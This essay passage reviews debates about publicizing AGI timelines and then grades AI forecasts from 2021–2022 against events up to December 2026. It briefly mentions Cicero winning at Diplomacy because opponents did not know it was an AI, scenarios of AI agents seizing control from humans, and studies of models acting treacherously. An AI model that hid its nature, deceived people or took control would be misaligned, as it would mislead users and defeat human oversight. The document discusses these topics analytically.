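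He told readers of Cold Takes that he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases, but that he shouldn't give examples. He was especially worried about national security officials, who in his view cared a great deal about staying ahead of other countries and much less about threats to the whole world. He proposed explaining more, and particularly wanted people to understand that misaligned AI would threaten whoever built it, so building it first would offer no protection.

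People who fully understand the danger may still race if they fear that someone worse will win. In 2022 an EA Forum writer gave two historical examples. Physicists such as Leo Szilard pressed for an American atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but Hitler decided against a large programme in 1942. In the late 1950s, analysts at RAND, a military research institute, supported a rapid American missile build-up because they believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had about 40.

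The writer feared that people working on AI risk would one day back a rush to AGI for the same kind of mistaken reason. Some were already open to the idea. *AGI in sight*, which Conjecture published in early 2023, lists arguments against slowing down, one of which is that AGI should come as soon as possible so that careful people can study it for longer before anyone else has it.

Bensinger thought the bigger problem was that information about AGI spread too slowly, because people were afraid of sounding strange. He recommended that everyone be "way too blunt and candid". The fire-alarm author had given a related answer, that the leading researchers already knew about AGI's power.

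There is little evidence that the posts of 2021 and 2022 sped up AI development. Karnofsky's unnamed cases are the most direct testimony, but nobody else can check them, and he didn't say whether forum posts had played any part. The LessWrong commenter thought talk of short timelines had encouraged OpenAI's work on scaling, but was referring to talk that came before these posts. AI companies had plenty of other reasons to hurry. Piper reported that many of them openly named AGI as their goal, that investors were staking billions of dollars on better models, and that many people in Washington already feared losing to China.

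If a few forum posts added to this pressure, the effect would be very hard to detect. An engineer who joined an AI company after reading "AGI Ruin" would have little reason to say so on a forum where many people would disapprove. The lack of known cases suggests the effect was not large, but it can't show there was none.

### Could anyone steer public fear?

In the 2021 chat, a participant asked Yudkowsky whether it was hopeless to try to make the public so afraid that every AGI project became difficult. He replied that this might delay AGI by three months, or perhaps two years, but would use up a lot of goodwill. He couldn't see the point of a delay if nobody knew how to solve alignment. If somebody did find a solution, a frightened public might obstruct the project trying to use it. He also expected officials to use the fear to argue for a government AGI project, which he thought would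 be much harder to improve than DeepMind.

The participant suggested that public opposition to genetically modifying humans had slowed that research by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that nobody had steered this opposition. He said the public had been hostile from the start, had rejected good uses along with bad ones, and had driven the research to other countries. He thought public fear was powerful but did not "move in the smart direction". He said he wasn't dismissing the whole strategy but couldn't see how it would succeed.

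Yudkowsky's objection to delay, like his indifference to dates in "AGI Ruin", depends on his view that alignment research is making no real progress. He also judged the campaign by whether its organisers could precisely control the public's reaction, but the participant's example suggested that a campaign might do some good without such control.

A commenter in the fire-alarm discussion of April 2022 agreed that no campaign could plant exactly the right ideas in people's minds. After years of watching the public discuss nuclear weapons and China, the commenter had concluded that simple, emotionally gripping ideas always win. But the commenter thought the wrong ideas might be good enough, because people who were intensely afraid of something like the Terminator might still stop the companies from building AGI. The commenter was very unsure whether this was wise, and nobody in the discussion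 set out a plan for doing it.

### What ChatGPT changed

After ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, anyone with an internet connection could talk to a language model and form an opinion. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Goudarzi (2023), a journalist writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that month, noted that concern had grown since ChatGPT, but called the idea of AI using human-like abilities for malign ends "science fictionish".

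MIRI admitted in its 2024 strategy update that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than it had expected, and their responses "pretty reasonable". In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI's chief executive, who attended, wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of the year.

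This led MIRI to reconsider its reasons for not campaigning. It had always thought a worldwide halt would be very hard to agree on and enforce, and until recently it had put more hope in a technical solution. Now it had less hope of one and more hope that governments might act. It made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI its main objective. One of its researchers, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed, because she thought MIRI would achieve more by giving government advisers and AI companies stronger technical arguments than by addressing the public with philosophical ones.

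The reaction in 2023 counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that the public would respond badly, but it doesn't show that the public would have responded as well in 2021. By 2023 many people had used ChatGPT, and two of the field's most respected scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had spoken publicly about the danger. A campaign in 2021 would have had neither advantage. MIRI was also judging the reception of its own message, and may have noticed encouraging responses more than discouraging ones.

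### Would it have helped to speak earlier?

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two of Conjecture's leaders, published an essay called "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They argued that people who hide their beliefs are lying if this predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever their intentions. They also thought hiding beliefs was bad strategy, because people who won't say what they believe can't act together. For example, they said, the AI safety community couldn't even agree to state that AGI research should stop.

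Under Conjecture's policy, Leahy and Alfour were the first and second people in charge of its secrets, but keeping secrets is compatible with objecting to lies. A company that tells people it is hiding its methods, and why, isn't leading them to believe anything false. By the same test, Karnofsky was not lying in 2016 when he told readers that he couldn't share everything behind his forecast. The charge of lying better fits the hosts of the confidential talk in 2018, if they let people go on thinking that their timelines were longer than they were.

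A commenter on the essay objected to having a single rule, arguing that some ideas about AI are wrongly kept secret and others wrongly made public, so people have to judge each case separately. The commenter agreed that silence can do massive harm, but thought that telling everyone can sometimes do more. This advice is sensible for technical ideas, but less helpful to someone deciding whether to admit that they expect AGI within ten years. Leahy and Alfour were complaining mainly about people's reluctance to admit this.

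Soares's 2025 argument for speaking out courageously implies that the earlier caution did harm, because years of hedging may have taught people to dismiss the danger. But much of his experience of speaking out was probably with audiences who already knew about ChatGPT.

Another comment from 2025 defends the retracted fire-alarm post. The commenter thought the post's critics had been wrong, and that effective altruists would have been in a better position if they had started using their influence in 2022 to talk about short timelines and AI risk. As evidence, the commenter wrote that people who disagreed with the post had lost their bets, and that ChatGPT came out a month after the retraction, though the gap was actually almost eight months, from 10 April to 30 November. The commenter also believed, without giving a source, that Anthropic already had the first version of its chatbot Claude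 when the post appeared, so people in the community could have known what was coming. If so, AI companies were keeping more from the public than reticent forum writers were.

The longer gap makes the case for an early campaign slightly stronger, since eight months would have given its organisers more time to prepare. But the lost bets show only that the critics had underestimated how fast AI would pass certain tests, and many of the objections in April 2022 had been about the campaign, not the forecast. The success of MIRI's outreach in 2023 doesn't refute those objections, because finding people willing to listen doesn't show that an enforceable agreement was achievable.

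One reader of the fire-alarm post had given a different reason for not waiting. If effective altruists delayed too long, this reader expected members of the public to start protesting without them. AI researchers might then dismiss the whole subject as a complaint from people who didn't understand the technology, which would make a more careful warning harder to deliver later.

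## How accurate were the forecasts published in 2021 and 2022?

Before 2021, one reason not to publish AGI forecasts was that failed ones would embarrass their authors and damage a young field. By December 2026, some of the forecasts that people had published anyway could be checked, including nearly everything in Kokotajlo's story, the first deadline in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, and a disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky about the Mathematical Olympiad. It was still too early to judge the forecasts of AGI itself.

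### Kokotajlo's story, year by year

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a LessWrong user graded 35 predictions that Kokotajlo had made for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

A reader noticed that the grader's totals for the last two columns, 8 and 6, didn't add up. The proportion of predictions Kokotajlo got right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. He had expected this, writing that events would diverge from his story. The grader also rated how hard each prediction had been to make. All the wrong ones went beyond what experts already agreed on.

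These grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. Some of the predictions were also vague, such as "the hype is building".

Two events that Kokotajlo placed later in the story happened in 2022. The United States restricted chip exports to China that autumn, which he had expected in 2024. An AI called Cicero played the negotiation game Diplomacy about as well as good human players, three years earlier than he had predicted. Kokotajlo recalled in his interview with Collier that Cicero managed this only because its opponents didn't know it was an AI. Its developers thought people who knew might trick it into giving everything away.

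His best prediction for 2023 was that the largest models would earn back their training costs within about a year. Collier pointed out that OpenAI's annual revenue reached roughly $2 billion by the end of 2023, and that few people had expected anything like this in 2021.

Kokotajlo's forecasts were least accurate for 2024. He expected excitement about AI to fade, chatbot user growth to slow, and new factories to ease the chip shortage. The grader found that seven chip factories had opened since 2022, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo accepted that he had overestimated how fast companies could build factories. He was much closer on the largest training run, which he put at about 5 × 10^25 operations. A reader compared this with Grok-2, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, which took about 3 × 10^25.

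Kokotajlo had also written that nobody would train anything "substantially bigger" in 2024. The grader ranked this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as at least partly wrong because companies did train some bigger models. Both readings are reasonable, since Kokotajlo never specified how much bigger a model had to be.

For 2025 he correctly predicted that researchers would care more about letting models work longer before answering. AI agents that browse the internet and use a computer also arrived about when he expected. He had imagined developers training language models on large numbers of games, but they used problems in mathematics, programming and web research instead. He now thinks he should have calculated the business side more carefully, because processing the images in a video game is expensive and few customers would pay for it.

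*What 2026 looks like* ends with AI assistants finally becoming useful for serious work, and in early 2026 both Kokotajlo and Collier thought this was happening. Kokotajlo had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly, and he estimated that the actual number was already in the billions.

His worst mistake was about politics. He predicted that by 2026 AI propaganda would have divided the internet into separate territories, with American conservatives using their own email, payment systems and social networks. Musk bought Twitter and Donald Trump founded Truth Social, but neither event depended on AI, and many people on the left stayed on Twitter. Kokotajlo suggested that technology companies had become less willing to favour one side openly. He conceded that he had probably been wrong, but added that AI propaganda might be as widespread as he had feared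 without anyone noticing, because the people who run it don't publish their results. That is possible, but it can't count as a successful prediction if nobody can check it.

The grader thought Kokotajlo generally predicted technology better than its effects on society and, if anything, underestimated what AI would be able to do.

### The seven milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu conceded their bet early, so nobody had to rule formally on each of the seven events. In 2025 a LessWrong commenter observed that the events involving benchmarks and mathematics had all happened, while the two involving the physical world had not.

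| Event | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Above 80% on every subject in MMLU | Happened by 2025 |
| 10^30 operations, or $1 billion of rented hardware, for one model | Unclear |
| Above 90% on MATH | Happened by 2025 |
| Above 80% on competition-level APPS problems | Happened by 2025 |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | Happened in July 2025 |
| Robot handles the dishes | Not shown to the standard of the bet |
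| Tesla makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not shown to the standard of the bet |

The threshold of 10^30 operations is 20,000 times larger than the training run Kokotajlo predicted for 2024, so a company would be far more likely to reach the $1 billion threshold first. Companies rarely publish what a model cost to train.

Barnett later went through the list and was shocked by how badly he had judged it. He had believed other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult, and downloaded it only after a new model did surprisingly well. He estimated that about 80% of the problems needed only a standard procedure. The previous best score on MATH, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, an already old model. An incorrect program could pass the checks in APPS, and guessing was enough to score 25% on MMLU. He concluded that the tests had been easier than he thought, and that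 AI's success on them was less important than it looked.

He also worried that losing would destroy his credibility. A reader told him that making the bet had been virtuous and that very few people had been willing to take the other side. He still suspected he had been right about the dishes.

Robots came closer to doing the dishes in 2026. In July, Jin (2026) reported in *Робот Unitree G1 научился убирать вещи, загружать посудомойку и выполнять другие дела* that the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, had learned to load a dishwasher. In September, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) described in *HomeBody* a G1 that tidied a kitchen it had never seen, collecting bags of coffee and throwing away old cartons. OpenAI's Astra model chose what the robot did next.

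The bet required a robot that worked quickly and risked breaking a dish in fewer than 1% of its tests, with evidence that included its failure rate. Commercial robots seem to be well short of this. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes a humanoid cleaning a reporter's flat while people a few miles away controlled it. The company offered cheap cleaning to collect training data. On 3 December, DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026) called folding a single towel one of the trickiest tasks robots had yet attempted.

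Tesla's progress is harder to judge. The bet counts any mistake that a person must correct to prevent a crash, a gross traffic violation or a failure to reach the destination, and it requires figures from Tesla covering all normal roads and weather. Richman's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (September 2026) describes one owner's car that had gone a fifth of the required distance. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) explains that ordinary owners must still supervise the software and remain responsible for the car at all times.

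Tesla also runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. In July it announced that they had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, used crash reports from the federal road safety regulator to count 24 crashes in nearly two million driverless miles up to September, or about one every 80,000 miles. The first crash was in May, before Tesla's announcement, so the company presumably didn't consider the early crashes notable.

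Neither figure settles the bet. Other drivers may have caused some of the crashes, and a car can make a major mistake without crashing. In three of the 24 cases, a remote operator was driving, usually because the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Tesla's rivals Waymo and Zoox can already offer paid driverless rides in California, which is more progress than Kokotajlo's story predicted. In the part about 2023, he wrote that self-driving cars didn't seem likely any time soon.

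### Scoring the Olympiad forecast

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something concrete they disagreed about, and settled on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano first put the chance below 4%, then raised his estimate to 8% after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano published both figures in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and treated Yudkowsky's as exactly 16% when Yudkowsky didn't raise it.

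In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that the Olympiad's graders marked its answers by the same criteria as the students'. The year before, DeepMind's systems had won silver, but experts had to translate the problems for them, and the systems took two to three days. Gemini read the problems in English and finished within the normal time limit. OpenAI also announced a gold-medal result and said it had tested its model under the students' rules, without tools or internet access (statement reproduced by Willison in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

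Yudkowsky had spoken of what would be possible by the end of 2025, which would have given AI another five months after that year's Olympiad. But on a copy of the betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano argued for the stricter condition that the AI must exist before the Olympiad. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, so in an everyday sense both were wrong. The standard way to compare their forecasts is to take an observer's initial odds on whose judgement is better and multiply them by the ratio of the probabilities the two men gave to what happened. Here the ratio is 0.16/0.08, or two to one in Yudkowsky's favour, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour him by 67% to 33%.

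If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour, and the same observer would have favoured him by only 52% to 48%. Christiano stood to lose more than he could gain because his forecast was more confident. One reader in the discussion was more accurate than Yudkowsky, giving a probability of 30%, which beats his 16% by nearly two to one. Another reported having bet the market down from 58% to 40%, and either figure would have been more accurate than both men's forecasts.

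A two-to-one ratio is weak evidence about who understands AI better. Christiano cautioned that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the Olympiad for long, and that it would be reasonable not to change one's opinion of them much. One reader thought an adjustment of about 5% would be more sensible than doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky's views. The Olympiad question also had little to do with their main disagreement, about takeoff speed.

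Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that AI solved were all rated 25 or below, and the sixth was rated 50, which made it one of the three hardest since 2000. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had so many easy or medium problems. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4%, but had raised his estimate for gold because one of the four contests might well be easy.

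He had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, but by less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. In 2025 both systems failed on the hardest problem. A year later several systems got perfect scores.

### Forecasts that are still open

People who expected slow progress have done worse on the forecasts resolved so far, partly because the boldest forecasters chose later dates for AGI. Predictions of AGI by 2026 look less accurate. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had made them, but he thought far more people had dismissed AGI as science fiction. The public record omits predictions of short timelines that people kept private, so it probably makes short timelines look somewhat more accurate than they were.

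*[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous in three to seven years, a period that runs from April 2025 to April 2029. If that period passes safely, a sceptic who had said 10% will have given the actual outcome only about 1.3 times the probability implied by a 30% forecast (90% against 70%). If the danger arrives, the 30% forecast will have given it three times the sceptic's probability. The two sides may not agree on whether the danger has arrived, because the forecast named no event that would settle the question.

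Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, and Cotra's revised figure in 2022 was 35%. If it arrives by then, Cotra's forecast will have been better than one of exactly 10%, because she gave that outcome 3.5 times the probability. Otherwise the 10% forecast will have been better, by a factor of about 1.4. Because Karnofsky said "more than" 10%, almost no outcome could show that he was wrong. Cotra's median was 2040, and she gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by about 2026, so if it hasn't arrived by the end of that year, that will be the outcome she thought most likely.

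Some of Cotra's assumptions can already be checked. Scott Alexander, quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, judged that she had been close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. But she had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and Alexander put the real figure at 200%. With his figure, effective computation in her original model grows nearly sixfold a year instead of two and a half times, and AI developers make ten years of her expected progress in a little over five.

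Kokotajlo made a milder version of the same mistake. He predicted that better algorithms would cut the computation needed to train a large model to a tenth between 2020 and 2025. Efficiency gains of 200% a year would have cut it to less than a two-hundredth.

Cotra published a more recent set of forecasts in January 2026 and reviewed them that August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had listed five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with a 20% chance. By August, AI had done about three of the easier tasks. For example, an Anthropic model called Fable had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, and AI had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, though it was unclear whether they could write a publishable paper by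 themselves.

No AI had yet organised a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish. Cotra thought the task would show that AI agents were still unreliable and had poor judgement. Overall, though, she found that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected in January. She wrote that nothing so far had refuted the idea that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, "really could be this year".

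The Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI had moved to October 2027 when New Savanna last recorded it, in December 2022. By December 2026, that date was less than a year away. AI can now do many of the individual tasks required by the question, but a single system must be able to do them all to meet its criteria.

### Which AGI?

Soon after Barnett conceded, a reader told him that he ought to accept the fire-alarm author's view, because AI had beaten his milestones so far ahead of the deadline. Barnett refused, although he had already become much less sceptical by December 2022, when he posted *Updating my AI timelines*. He said that over the previous two years his median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant a system that did very well in college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant one that radically transformed human life.

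He thought regulation, war or other setbacks might delay the transformation even after the software was very impressive. He considered a date around 2034 most likely, but the many possible delays made his median later. A person can therefore use one definition from 2022 to say that AGI has arrived on time, or another to say that it is decades away.

A stricter definition of AGI, such as AI that can do every job a person can do remotely, doesn't solve this problem. In the discussion of *Broad timelines*, a forecaster pointed out that people might reserve 1% of those jobs for humans for legal or personal reasons unrelated to how powerful AI was. A definition that is easy to measure can therefore miss what made the forecast worth making.

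Measurable forecasts may also be biased towards early dates. Cotra noted that she had chosen her 2026 tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Developers can train a model on problems with clear answers, but what makes a wedding go well is much harder to specify. AI can therefore reach many specific milestones early while its effect on the economy arrives when forecast or later. The people who took Barnett and Besiroglu's bet deserve credit for predicting the milestones, but they haven't yet been proved right about the economic effect.

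### Being right about dates

Collier told Kokotajlo that his record made her nervous because he had been right about so much of the period to 2026, and in *AI 2027* he described AI agents that could take control from humans. She asked how much his success should increase her trust in him, and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

He pointed out that his first story covered only the few technological steps from text prediction to agents. *AI 2027* continues through large teams of agents, models that learn constantly, new designs and an intelligence explosion. It covers fewer years but more changes, so he thought it would probably be harder to get right. He also agreed that every extra layer of speculation makes a story less likely.

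A forecast of catastrophe also assumes that people will fail to align the AI they build. Suppose two people predict AGI in 2028, but one gives a 5% chance that it will kill everyone and the other gives 95%. If AGI arrives that year, both will have been right about the date, which gives no reason to prefer either estimate of the danger.

The behaviour of AI systems would be better evidence, but it is often ambiguous. Kokotajlo predicted that researchers in 2025 would set up situations in which a model could gain by acting treacherously, and that the results would be confusing. Collier thought this had certainly happened, and that people had then argued about what the results meant.

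Christiano and Yudkowsky had tried to find an early test of their views on catastrophe, an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not. They couldn't find a clear example that would resolve "before the end of days". One candidate was whether the world economy would double within four years at some point before the end of the world. Yudkowsky thought this less likely than Christiano did, but he could hardly win a bet against it until just before human extinction.

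Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan avoids that difficulty because Caplan paid in advance. If Yudkowsky loses on 1 January 2030, that will be evidence against the prediction of a catastrophe by that date, but much weaker evidence against predictions of a later one.
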